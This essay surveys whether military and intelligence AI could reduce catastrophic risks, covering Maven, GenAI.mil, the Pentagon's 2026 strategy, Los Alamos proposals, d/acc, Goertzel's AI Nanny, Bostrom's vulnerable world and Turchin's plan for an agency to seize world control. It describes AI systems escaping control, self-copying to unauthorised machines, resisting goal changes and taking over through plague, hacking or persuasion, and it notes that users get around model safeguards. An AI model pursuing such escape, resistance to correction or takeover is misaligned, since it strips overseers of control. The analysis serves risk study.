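# Using defence AI to reduce catastrophic risks

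## What defence AI does and what reducing catastrophic risk would ask of it

Defence AI is the artificial intelligence that armed forces and intelligence agencies use to search images, sort intelligence reports, watch for missile launches, protect computer networks and write documents. It includes systems they build themselves and general-purpose models they buy from commercial companies. One example is the Maven Smart System, a US software platform that combines drone video, satellite pictures and intelligence reports for commanders. Some researchers and officials believe that these systems, or the budgets and institutions behind them, could also protect people against dangers much larger than the wars armies bought them for. Others expect them not to help, or to cause harm.

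A catastrophic risk is a danger that could kill a large share of humanity or cripple civilisation. One example is an engineered pandemic, in which someone alters a virus so that it spreads more easily or kills more of the people who catch it, and the virus gets out. Other examples are nuclear war, a cyberattack that disables whole countries, and AI systems that escape human control. *Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, covers largely the same risks.

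A narrow AI system performs one kind of task and cannot take on unrelated ones. For example, a program that marks vehicles in drone footage cannot produce anything useful from a hospital's patient records. A model such as ChatGPT is general-purpose because it can summarise a report, write software and answer questions about biology.

The vulnerable period is the time when a means of mass harm exists but adequate protection against it does not. If a new laboratory method lets a small group build a highly contagious virus this year, and the vaccines and air filters that would stop it are ten years away, the vulnerable period is ten years.

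### The main families of defence AI

Image and signal analysis is the oldest of the families that rely on machine learning. People label many thousands of pictures ("truck", "launcher", "nothing"), and training adjusts the model until its labels match theirs. The model then labels each object it detects in new footage and gives it a confidence score. An analyst sees the objects that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but produces more false alarms, and no setting removes both. The same method works on radar returns, radio signals and underwater sound.

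Data fusion and targeting software sits on top of this. The best-known example is Maven, which grew out of Project Maven, an effort the Pentagon launched in 2017. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, an article on the official who runs the Pentagon's AI office, describes an interface on which users identify targets, weigh possible responses and follow the outcome without changing systems. The hard part is working out that a shape in a satellite picture, a radio intercept and a line in a written report all concern the same vehicle. Maven has since spread to logistics, troop readiness and budgeting, and a Pentagon official put its users at more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

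Defence officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, and that it processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). These figures measure speed and volume, but not how many of the targets were correctly identified. Accuracy matters more for a system that has to warn of a catastrophe.

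Missile warning works under much tighter time limits. Infrared sensors on satellites pick up the heat of a rocket's exhaust shortly after launch, ground radars follow the object later in its flight, and software estimates where it will come down. Officers then judge whether the signal is real. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, so the officers and the head of government have only minutes to decide what to do. States publish little about how much of this work they now do with machine learning.

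Cyber defence has changed most in the past year, because defenders have begun to use general-purpose models to look for flaws in software before attackers find them. Help Net Security's *NATO’s AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026) reports that the EU's cyber agency, ENISA, and CERT-EU, the response team for EU institutions, reviewed 27 software projects with several models. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes; the 300 billion is NATO's peak monthly use.) The software's maintainers assessed 88 potential flaws from the review and confirmed about 84 of them (95%). The rate of false alarms was therefore low, but the result doesn't show how many flaws the models missed, which defenders also have to worry about.

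General-purpose chatbots and agents are the newest family. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out several steps in a row with little supervision. Most of the work is routine. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a chatbot that tells Army recruiters which waiver an applicant needs, and an agent that cut one of the 101st Airborne Division's cyber tasks from 100 hours to 15. The 15-hour figure comes from the officer whose team built the agent.

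The common complaint that defence AI is too narrow to help with anything except war applies to image classifiers, which can't process a question about a virus. It applies less well to general-purpose models, which are becoming more common. A chatbot will answer such a question, but the answer may be wrong.

### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy and GenAI.mil

The United States offers the best-documented example of how quickly an armed force can adopt these tools. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued a six-page AI strategy that orders the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. It sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects":

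- Swarm Forge, in which combat units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI;
- Agent Network, which develops agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike;
- Ender's Foundry, for simulation;
- Open Arsenal, which is to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years";
- Project Grant, on deterrence;
- GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial models;
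- Enterprise Agents, for office work.

None of the seven projects has the stated purpose of preventing pandemics or controlling runaway AI. Project Grant's purpose comes closest to preventing war, but the memorandum describes it in a single vague line, though the classified annexes it mentions may contain more. Using this programme against catastrophic risks would therefore mean redirecting it or borrowing parts of it.

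The memorandum also states that new commercial models should reach military users within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not set by statute. Officials are to remove whatever slows fielding in several areas, including test, evaluation and certification. One sentence bears directly on catastrophic risk, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In AI research, alignment means the match between what a system does and what its makers intend. The memorandum does not define the word, and Hegseth's department may have meant something looser, such as agreement between offices, but the sentence puts speed first on either reading.

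GenAI.mil launched a month before the strategy. Staff first saw it on 9 December 2025, in a pop-up that read "I want YOU to use AI". At least one senior Army official and their office wondered whether hackers had sent it, according to Fortune (2026). The portal first offered only Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic's Claude is missing because the company and the Pentagon disagreed over terms. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and use in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded access for every lawful purpose and then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". A federal judge found that label illegal in August.

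Officials have given several counts of the platform's users, and the counts do not agree:

| When | Claim | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million people use AI "every day" | DefenseScoop (2026) |
| After six months | More than 1.6 million people have used it, with tens of millions of prompts | CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office |
| 22 September 2026 | 1.7 million of 3 million staff have used it, about 500,000 of them nearly every day | Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* |
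| 24 September 2026 | More than 2 million users in one week | Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* |

By the AI office's own figures, 1.6 million people entered tens of millions of prompts over half a year, or between about 12 and 60 each. If 1.5 million people had each entered one prompt a day, they would have produced 45 million in a month, so the June claim of daily use is hard to believe. The figure of half a million regular users looks the most plausible of the four. The figures of two million in a week and 1.7 million in total contradict each other unless the two officials were counting different things.

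The data the models can access matters as much as who uses them. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* promised access at Impact Level 5 "and above". Impact Level 5 is the tier for sensitive but unclassified data, and the August additions were cleared for it. In September James Mazol, a senior research official, still described access on the secret and top-secret networks as a plan. So the half-million regular users were mostly doing paperwork, and the data relevant to a covert weapons programme sat on other networks. At the same conference, Cameron Stanley, who heads the AI office, said the department also lacks the computing capacity to put AI into everything.

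An executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) has become the Super Intelligence Office. The new name does not reflect a technical advance. Outside government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical future system that surpasses human abilities. In November, Vincent (2026) found in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new office's website named only two of its leaders and that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs Maven. This lack of information matters for any scheme that requires someone to be accountable for an alarm.

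### Three jobs, and who has to act

The Federation of American Scientists uses a standard formula from security studies: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat covers the people or systems that could do harm, including their intentions and abilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence covers the damage that follows. Because the terms are multiplied, halving any one of them halves the risk. Nobody can put trustworthy numbers on them for an event such as an engineered pandemic, but the formula helps to show that a defence system would have to reduce at least one of the three.

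The first job is to detect a danger early. The system might warn of an unfamiliar genetic sequence in a city's sewage, a heat plume over a missile field, or an AI agent copying itself to a machine it isn't authorised to use. A warning changes any of the three terms only if someone with authority believes it and acts, and who that is depends on the danger. Officers and a head of government act on a missile warning. Public-health laboratories have to confirm a suspicious pathogen, and a health ministry then decides what to do, because an intelligence agency generally can't close an airport or direct a hospital. For an AI system that misbehaves, the first person able to act is probably an engineer at the company that runs it.

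These people also need a way to tell good warnings from bad ones. Ynetnews, citing CNN, reports that a false AI-assisted assessment almost led US forces to board a Chinese ship. It also reports that, according to US officials, no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before acting on it.

The second job is to contain the danger once it has begun, which lowers the consequence. People mostly use software for advice at this stage. It can forecast where an outbreak will spread next or which hospitals will run short of oxygen, but health authorities impose the quarantine, manufacturers make the vaccine and people decide whether to comply. In a nuclear crisis, leaders on both sides have to stop the exchange from growing. With an uncontrolled AI, the owners of data centres would have to cut off its computers, and foreign governments would have to agree or give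 way if some of those computers were abroad. Computer networks are the exception, because a defensive program can isolate an infected machine by itself within seconds. Its operators can let it do so because a mistaken disconnection is usually easy to reverse, unlike a mistaken quarantine of a city.

The third job is to shorten the vulnerable period. Each year of the period adds some risk, so shortening it reduces the total even if no single year becomes safer. Scientists, manufacturers and regulators can provide protection sooner, for instance by developing vaccines faster. Governments can also delay the dangerous technology by restricting who may obtain certain equipment, materials or AI models, though inspectors and courts then have to enforce the restrictions. AI can help with the first approach as a research tool and with the second by finding violations. But it can also lengthen the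 period, because much of this technology is dual use. For example, a model that finds software flaws for defenders to fix can also find them for criminals to exploit.

A small case from cyber defence shows all three jobs and the part people played in them. Help Net Security reports that CERT Polska, a Polish cybersecurity response team, used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. Its researchers directed the search and checked each finding on real systems. MikroTik wrote the fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had already seen. Each router, though, stays vulnerable until its owner installs the update. The case was also unusually favourable, with three advantages that would be missing in an outbreak of a new virus or a nuclear crisis: one company could rewrite the flawed code, the researchers could test the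 fixes in advance, and a false alarm would have taken up only some hours of an engineer's time.

Writers on the subject take roughly four positions. Some would adapt defence institutions and tools to one risk at a time. A second group would use a lead in intelligence to police dangerous technology, and a third would have rival states monitor each other. The fourth holds that defence AI adds more risk than it removes. The groups disagree on whether the tools carry over to other dangers, whether they can detect a catastrophe early enough or contain one, whether they would shorten the vulnerable period, and whether building them would set off an arms race.

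## The case for adapting defence institutions and tools to one risk at a time

Some writers think defence bodies should take on one catastrophic risk at a time. The first step is to pick a danger, such as an engineered virus, and work out which protection is missing. An army, intelligence agency or weapons laboratory then adapts a tool or pays for a new one. A country can do this without a treaty or a lead over its rivals. It can also drop one project and keep the others.

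The case draws on work by weapons scientists, researchers on human extinction and a cryptocurrency developer. They disagree about how much to trust armed forces.

### Two clocks

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that the United States can't stay secure just by finishing the weapons programmes it has already funded. All three have posts at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs and still works on the US nuclear arsenal.

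They describe defence planning as relying on two clocks. One marks how fast a country develops its defences, and the other marks how fast science gives its adversaries new options. For example, construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should end in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. Planners therefore have to guess what an enemy will be able to do decades from now. They could guess fairly well while science moved at a familiar pace, but Generous and colleagues expect AI to end that. They give three examples of results that an analyst working around 2010 or 2015 would have placed generations away:

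| Field | Earlier pace | Result with AI | When the earlier pace would have got there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protein structure | Accuracy on the most complex proteins rose from about 14% to 32% between 1994 and 2016 | AlphaFold's predictions nearly match laboratory measurements | The 2070s |
| Weather simulation | Computing speed doubled every 18 months | FourCastNet runs up to 45,000 times faster than older methods | 2045 |
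| New materials | Researchers found about 2,500 stable structures a year | A model found nearly 400,000 | After about 160 years |

The cases in the table were chosen because they were successes, so they don't show how much AI speeds up science in general. In all three, a computer also does most of the work. The 400,000 materials are predictions, and chemists would still have to make and test them. But this gap between computing and physical work supports the argument about the clocks, because ideas for new weapons could multiply while shipyards and warhead plants stay slow.

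AI also makes it much cheaper to try an idea. Suppose a government wants a faster way to factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. Six mathematicians at $20,000 a month each cost about $1.4 million a year, and a very efficient team might produce one promising idea a year. Generous and colleagues estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars, or less than a dollar each. At those prices, an AI-generated idea is worth trying even if it is a million times less likely to work than the team's.

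This reasoning holds only where answers are easy to check. A computer can check a factorisation almost instantly by multiplying the factors, but finding out whether a vaccine protects people takes a clinical trial. Being able to generate ideas easily will therefore help codebreakers and hackers sooner than it helps vaccine makers.

The proposal is to keep the old defences and add new ones, because deterrence will not cover every new threat. A state that launches a nuclear missile expects retaliation, since satellites would detect the launch and nuclear forensics (the analysis of bomb material and debris) would help trace the weapon. A virus that spreads for weeks before anyone falls ill might leave no such evidence. An AI system outside human control might not respond to threats at all.

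### What the Los Alamos authors recommend

Four of the recommendations are for the national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons, which belong to the Department of Energy:

- The laboratories should warn officials more clearly about how threats are changing and what the response requires. The authors admit that they have not done this effectively so far.
- They should build an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a large computing facility where AI agents would look for new threats and for protections against them.
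- They should move scientific, technical and office work to AI-assisted methods, which will mean hard budget decisions and new structures.
- They should set up a separate organisation inside the laboratories, shielded from the usual rules and habits, to try out new ways of working quickly.

Other proposals are for the country as a whole. The government should run a very large search for the threats AI can create, and work more closely with AI companies so that defence scientists can use the most capable models. To prepare for an AI outside human control, it should add its own monitoring to the companies' and study such systems on an air-gapped machine, one with no connection to other networks. It should keep its methods of detecting malicious behaviour out of the text companies use to train their models. It should have trained teams and equipment ready before an emergency. Generous and colleagues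 think that Congress would have to legislate for this emergency work, and that the country needed all these steps several years ago.

GenAI.mil opened a month after the paper came out. It only partly met the request for better access to models, because much of the work the authors have in mind involves classified information and the platform isn't yet available on classified networks.

The AI Factory is the most ambitious of the proposals and has the weakest support. The authors call it "a reasonable guess" that adversaries are using AI agents, or soon will be, to produce and assess tens of thousands of military breakthroughs each week. They offer no evidence for that figure, and it would be easier to believe if they had written "candidate ideas" instead of "breakthroughs". They also have an interest in the claim, because the laboratory's own AI office helped to fund the paper and the laboratories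 would run the factory. It is harder to dismiss their more modest claim that nobody can know what 100,000 agents on a supercomputer would find without trying it.

The paper also warns against relying on a risk-by-risk approach. It does not study specific threats one after another, because a list of separate fixes could give the false impression that the whole problem was under control. The two approaches can still be combined if the laboratories search widely for whole classes of threat and other agencies use the findings to decide which risk to address next and build specific protections against it.

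### Bringing a protective tool forward

A government that knows which protection it lacks must still get it in time. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue that people can develop particular uses of AI sooner instead of waiting for them. They focus on existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and sort the useful applications into three groups.

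Epistemic applications help people see what is coming and decide what to do about it. One example is a system that predicts new technologies and their strategic effects, with a track record good enough for rival governments to trust it. Coordination applications help people reach agreements and keep them. For instance, an AI arms inspector could examine a secret site and report only whether its owner was complying with a treaty. Risk-targeted applications address one danger directly. An example is a program that screens orders for synthetic genetic material so that a supplier doesn't unknowingly help a customer build a pandemic virus.

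The risk-targeted group fits the present position best. According to the paper, coordination tools could help a small clique take and keep power, which is especially worrying if the tools' owner also commands soldiers.

They expect that people could bring the most profitable or fashionable applications forward by only weeks or months, because companies are already working on them. Applications that would make little money could arrive many months or even years sooner. These estimates are their own judgements, and they haven't measured a speed-up in any real case.

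A small gain can still matter if it changes the order in which capabilities arrive. Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in *d* months and the matching protective capability in *p* months, after which people need *b* months to build and install the protection. The vulnerable period is *p* + *b* − *d* months, or zero if the result is negative. With *d* = 24, *p* = 25 and *b* = 2, it lasts three months. If researchers bring the protective capability forward by four months, the protection is in place one month before the danger arrives.

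Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt mention the building time only in a footnote, but it can outweigh everything else. If installation takes 24 months instead of two, the same four-month gain cuts the vulnerable period from 25 months to 21. That is still worth having. If every month carried the same danger, it would even be a better result than in the two-month case, because it removes four months of exposure instead of three. Having the defence installed before the threat arrives is especially valuable when much of the danger comes at the start, for example because an attacker is waiting for the capability.

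The essay describes several ways to gain this time. Developers can collect specialised data and write tests that show whether a system does the job well. They can improve the software around an existing model, which often raises its performance without new training. Companies and governments can reserve computing power for protective work. Institutions can also prepare to adopt a tool as soon as it works.

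### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he divides technologies into those that make attack easier and those that make defence easier, and wants people to build the defensive ones faster. He calls this policy d/acc, short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. In *d/acc* (2025) he adds that the technologies must not depend on giving central authorities more power.

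Buterin applies the idea to four fields. Large-scale physical defence includes missile interceptors, but he thinks people underrate sturdy infrastructure. He expects broken supply chains to cause most deaths in a nuclear war, rather than blast and radiation, so a town that can feed itself and stay online is better defended without being much more able to attack anyone. Biological defence covers clean air, tests and vaccines. Cyber defence covers attacks where everyone can agree who the attacker is, such as theft from a digital wallet, while information defence covers cases where people disagree about that, such as disputes over misleading claims. The last three fields match the ways he thinks an AI might take over the world, which are releasing a plague, hacking computers and persuading people.

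His most detailed example is a fictional outbreak in 2042. Pocket devices test the air for the new virus, and about 60% of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Filters in buildings have already reduced the spread, so each case infects fewer than one other person and the outbreak dies out within two months. The story shows a form of protection that works without anyone finding the attacker, but it is not a forecast, and its numbers don't come from an epidemiological model.

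Defensive acceleration has attracted support in British technology policy circles. Matt Clifford, who co-led the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, called it "one of the most important ideas in the world today", according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed Buterin. Entrepreneur First, the start-up incubator Clifford co-founded, launched a programme inspired by Buterin's essay.

Buterin, however, would be reluctant to put defence bodies in charge. In his 2025 essay he names militaries as the actors most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and he points out that governments tend to exempt them from safety rules. He also objects that enthusiasm for military technology requires trusting the dominant power, now and in the future. His proposed emergency brake on AI chips would require three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, to approve the chips' continued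 use each week. A secret protective programme inside an intelligence agency would not meet his standards.

As a compromise, defence bodies could pay for protective goods that other people own and can inspect, such as open vaccine designs or air filters. Buterin worries that many useful projects lack a business model, but he would rather fund them through decentralised schemes than through a ministry.

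### What defence bodies can add

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt write for researchers and company founders, not military leaders, but defence bodies already have several of the things their plan requires.

Defence institutions have launch-detection satellites, nuclear forensics methods and decades of classified reports, which give them data that no company can collect. Developers could use this data to train and test a warning system. The weapons laboratories also know of designs that the United States developed but never deployed. That knowledge helps them judge whether an AI agent has found a workable new weapon, and they can't publish it for outsiders to use.

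Defence bodies also have secure computing. To study how a dangerous AI system behaves, a university would have to build an isolated facility and vet its staff. A weapons laboratory already works under such rules, but it would need far more computing power than it has, which is one reason the Los Alamos paper calls for the AI Factory.

Defence ministries' budgets can support a programme for thirty years without a profit. This matters for protection against events that may never happen, because a vaccine for a virus that doesn't yet exist has no paying patients. A ministry can also guarantee to be the first buyer. If it orders ten million reusable respirators in advance, the manufacturer can build the factory before a pandemic creates a market. The armed forces have brought costly technologies into general use before, such as satellite navigation. But the institutions that can wait this long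 for results are also slow, and typically take a decade to make even modest changes to a warhead.

Finally, defence institutions have legal powers. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a forum post written partly with AI, otto.barten and Martin (2025) compare the organisations that might run a defensive AI. A private security company may have few legal options outside its clients' computers. Police can act only on their own territory and only after someone breaks the law. An army can act abroad and a security service can act in secret, but either could start a war by doing so, and an army generally can't act against its own citizens. Depending on who runs it, a defensive AI might also have legal access to money, staff and the cooperation of the authorities. However, otto.barten and Martin also see a serious handicap, because the defending AI has to obey the law while an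 attacking AI can steal money and take over other people's servers.

### Whether faster tools mean faster AI

Work on useful AI applications could make dangerous systems arrive sooner by bringing money and talent into AI. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that this risk depends on how close the application is to AI research itself. A negotiation tool, for example, is far from AI research. It might add to excitement about AI and attract investment, but it would also draw skilled people away from building more powerful models, so the net effect is probably very small.

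Automated research is different, because progress in one field can help to automate others. Forethought would weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against the extra time people would have to prepare if it weren't built. Forethought gives no general answer, because people disagree about how harmful it would be for powerful AI to arrive sooner.

By this test, a program that looks for unusual genetic sequences in sewage is fairly safe to speed up. The AI Factory is a harder case. It would run large numbers of research agents on a supercomputer, and the methods its staff developed could spread to ordinary AI research. Its search for threats would also produce weapon ideas that someone might steal or use. Generous and colleagues accept that one of their ideas, a wider range of ways to strike back, could lead to an arms race.

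Forethought also considers whether the effort might be wasted because companies would have built the tool anyway or a better model would soon replace it. It recommends choosing work that markets neglect or that involves experiments on biological timescales, and making things that outlast any one model, such as good datasets. Defence bodies are better suited to that kind of work than to competing with software companies on speed.

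The obvious alternative is to slow down dangerous technology. Forethought would include this among its approaches, but considers it harder than building defences because one developer who refuses to stop can undo everyone else's restraint, whereas a single group can build a protective tool without others' agreement. Buterin said the most compelling criticism he received was a related one, that there may be no time to build good defences if very powerful AI is only a few years away. He responded by supporting legal liability and, if that proved too weak, an emergency brake that would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two while people prepared.

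### Threats from small groups

Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos are least confident about the threat from small groups. In November 2025 they did not think AI yet allowed an individual or a small group to threaten a society's survival, but they saw no reason why that should last. They consider three responses. The government could pay for a nationwide system of rapid countermeasures, AI companies could build safeguards into their models, and officials could do more to stop people acquiring weapons. They say they have not found a satisfactory answer. Users can often get around the safeguards, freely available models are not far behind the best commercial ones, and the United States can't control what foreign developers release.

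Barnett and Scher (2025) go further in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because some technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to use for attack than to defend against. If they are right, a defender who gets the same AI model on the same day as the attacker will still lose, and even a few months' head start may not be enough.

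Working on one risk at a time also has a built-in weakness. otto.barten and Martin recommend several imperfect layers of defence, but warn that an attacker who succeeds in one field may not need to succeed in any other. If three independent layers each stop 90% of attacks, only one attack in a thousand gets through. Secure software and stockpiled vaccines don't combine like this, because neither stops the attacks the other is meant to stop, so a country with excellent cyber defences and poor biological ones remains exposed to a plague.

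This makes Buterin's simpler measures more important to the case than the satellites and classified data. An air filter removes particles no matter who released them, and it works on a virus no laboratory has seen before. A defence ministry could buy filters for hospitals, power stations and food warehouses with a small part of its budget. It would have to buy them years before anyone knew whether they would be needed, and Generous and colleagues note that governments have long been reluctant to spend money on threats that may never arrive.

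## The case for using an intelligence lead to police dangerous technology

A country that protects itself against one danger at a time may still be harmed by one it hasn't yet prepared for. Some writers have therefore considered having a single power monitor the whole world and stop people from building any catastrophic technology. That power would need surveillance of every laboratory and data centre, and a large enough lead over other states to make them accept it.

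Few of these writers recommend the idea without reservations. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, thought in 2011 that an early version was probably worth trying. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why something like it might become necessary, but gave no overall verdict. Alexey Turchin, who studies risks to human survival, worked out how an intelligence agency might do it and called the plan dangerous.

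### The AI Nanny

Goertzel set out his proposal in a magazine essay, *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), and a journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves so quickly that nobody can predict what follows. Goertzel wanted to delay it until people understood how to make it go well.

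Goertzel's AI Nanny would be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control large numbers of robots. Its programmers would give it the goals of abolishing disease and scarcity, blocking technologies that threatened its work, and avoiding anything a strong majority of people would oppose. They would also design it to strongly resist changing its goals or rapidly raising its intelligence. It would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel chose for convenience.

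He bases the proposal on five premises. Halting technological progress is impractical. Small groups will be able to do more and more damage with less money and skill. People will become less able to monitor it all. A Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity. Finally, a permanent or very long ban on new technology is undesirable.

When critics said that a Nanny would require a world government, Goertzel answered "yes it would … sort of". Either one party would install it without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more than they do now. The first route fits badly with the Nanny's own goals, because a strong majority of people might well oppose being put under its control.

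Others worried that the Nanny would become a dictator. Goertzel replied that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no reason to drop them. He had a weaker answer to the worry that it might misread its goals. Its programmers would tell it to consider that it might be mistaken, but he admitted that it could misread that instruction too.

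The fourth premise has drawn the most damaging criticism. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that making a Nanny safe would mean solving almost all the problems of making a self-improving AI safe. If so, building a Nanny gains no time, because its builders would have to solve those problems first. In his own plan, Turchin tries to avoid this by using a less intelligent machine.

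### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom provides the best-known argument that the world may one day need such policing. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one so far by luck. His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with common household materials. Real nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to produce, but physicists didn't know this until they had done the research.

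According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features:

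- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance, meaning a reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

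Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He expects little from changing people's motives. He estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would reduce the risk from an easily used weapon by only about 5–10%, because nobody knows in advance how destructive the weapon would be. Suppose the number of attackers needed for devastation is equally likely to fall anywhere across four powers of ten, and the number of willing attackers lies somewhere in that range. Halving the number of willing attackers then lowers the probability of devastation by log₁₀ 2 ÷ 4, or about 7.5 percentage points.

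By the same arithmetic, a police force that stopped nine out of ten attackers would lower the probability by at most log₁₀ 10 ÷ 4, or 25 percentage points. This helps explain why Bostrom asks for policing of "extremely high reliability" and pictures surveillance far beyond anything in use today.

In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI programs interpret the recordings in real time and pass suspicious ones to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that watching everyone on Earth would cost about $140 per person per year, which is less than 1% of world output.

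Policing of this kind would deal with individuals but not states. Bostrom suggests that better control at home could make wars worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at collecting taxes, drafting soldiers and spreading propaganda. He therefore thinks the world would also need global governance to restrain states and to deal with any government that refused to police its own people.

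He comes close to the idea of an intelligence lead in one passage, where he writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a protective scheme on everyone else in a dire emergency. He doesn't recommend this, and he largely leaves out the arguments against surveillance and world government because he considers them well known.

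### Turchin's argument, step by step

Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* (2018) describes how a superpower might get into that position. He starts from the claim that there is no obvious way to make a self-improving superintelligence safe, and that one may arrive before anybody learns how. Good engineers don't build a potentially explosive system if they can neither prove it safe nor test it in stages. By that standard, nobody should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can.

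However, no authority can watch every laboratory, and Turchin thinks that rivalry between the United States and China makes a worldwide agreement unlikely. He also thinks that only global control supported by AI might be enough to prevent other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics. These views lead to a contradiction, because AGI must both exist and not exist. He resolves it by proposing a narrow system, which could get its power from huge amounts of data and a state's resources instead of from its own intelligence.

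He then argues that such a system could give its owner a lead. His favourite precedent is the machine Alan Turing built during the Second World War to help break the German Enigma code. It performed one task but gave the Allies far better information than their enemies had.

Turchin thinks the most likely owner is the intelligence agency of a nuclear superpower, because it already has money, computing power, sensors and experienced researchers, and can use published research without publishing its own. He cites estimates that the US National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, has about 40,000 staff and a budget of about $10 billion. In 2018 he also thought that the United States was losing momentum, partly because of leaks and protests by Google employees against military work, and that China might take the lead.

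An owner that doesn't know it is ahead can't safely act on its lead. In the 1940s the United States had nuclear superiority, but the Soviet Union vaguely claimed to know the secret, which made the Americans less sure of their position. Turchin concludes that the agency would first need an advantage in information, so that it could see what every rival could do. He believes the wartime codebreakers had this kind of certainty, because if Germany had owned similar machines, it would have realised how weak its codes were and switched to harder ones.

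The complete plan has four stages:

1. Gain a decisive advantage and know that you have it.
2. Use it to take over the world.
3. Set up a global surveillance system, the "AI Police", to control biological risks, nuclear weapons and unauthorised AI research.
4. Ban advanced AI research altogether, or let it advance slowly by some safe path.

The AI Police would identify every research centre capable of building a dangerous AI and install monitoring tools there. It would also look for early signs of forbidden work. Turchin compares this to a programme in New Orleans, where software from the data-analysis company Palantir used social-media activity to identify potential criminals for closer monitoring. Intelligence agencies already do most of these things, he writes, but the AI Police would have no blind spots. He worries most that it would miss problems at its own centre, because centralised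 organisations are often bad at monitoring themselves.

Turchin says the plan "is not what we recommend" and describes it as the most logical course for a hypothetical rational agent. He says there is nothing good about it and that he would much prefer all countries to set up a United Nations committee for preventing global risks, although he thinks this committee would need AI Police too. But he also lists the plan among the paper's highlights as "dangerous but realistic", and he ends by suggesting that it might be the only chance to stop a hostile superintelligence. He apparently dislikes the plan but thinks someone may have to attempt it.

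### Major and decisive advantages

Turchin borrows some of his terms from Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), which distinguishes two sizes of lead. A decisive strategic advantage, a term Sotala takes from Bostrom, is large enough for complete world domination. A major strategic advantage is large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, which for Sotala means serious harm on a global scale and at least ten million deaths. Turchin applies these terms to states, whereas Sotala was writing about AI systems that turn against people.

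A major advantage is a power to do harm, which is of little use for policing. Sotala notes that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war without superhuman intelligence. Several governments have had that power for decades, but none of them can inspect every laboratory on Earth.

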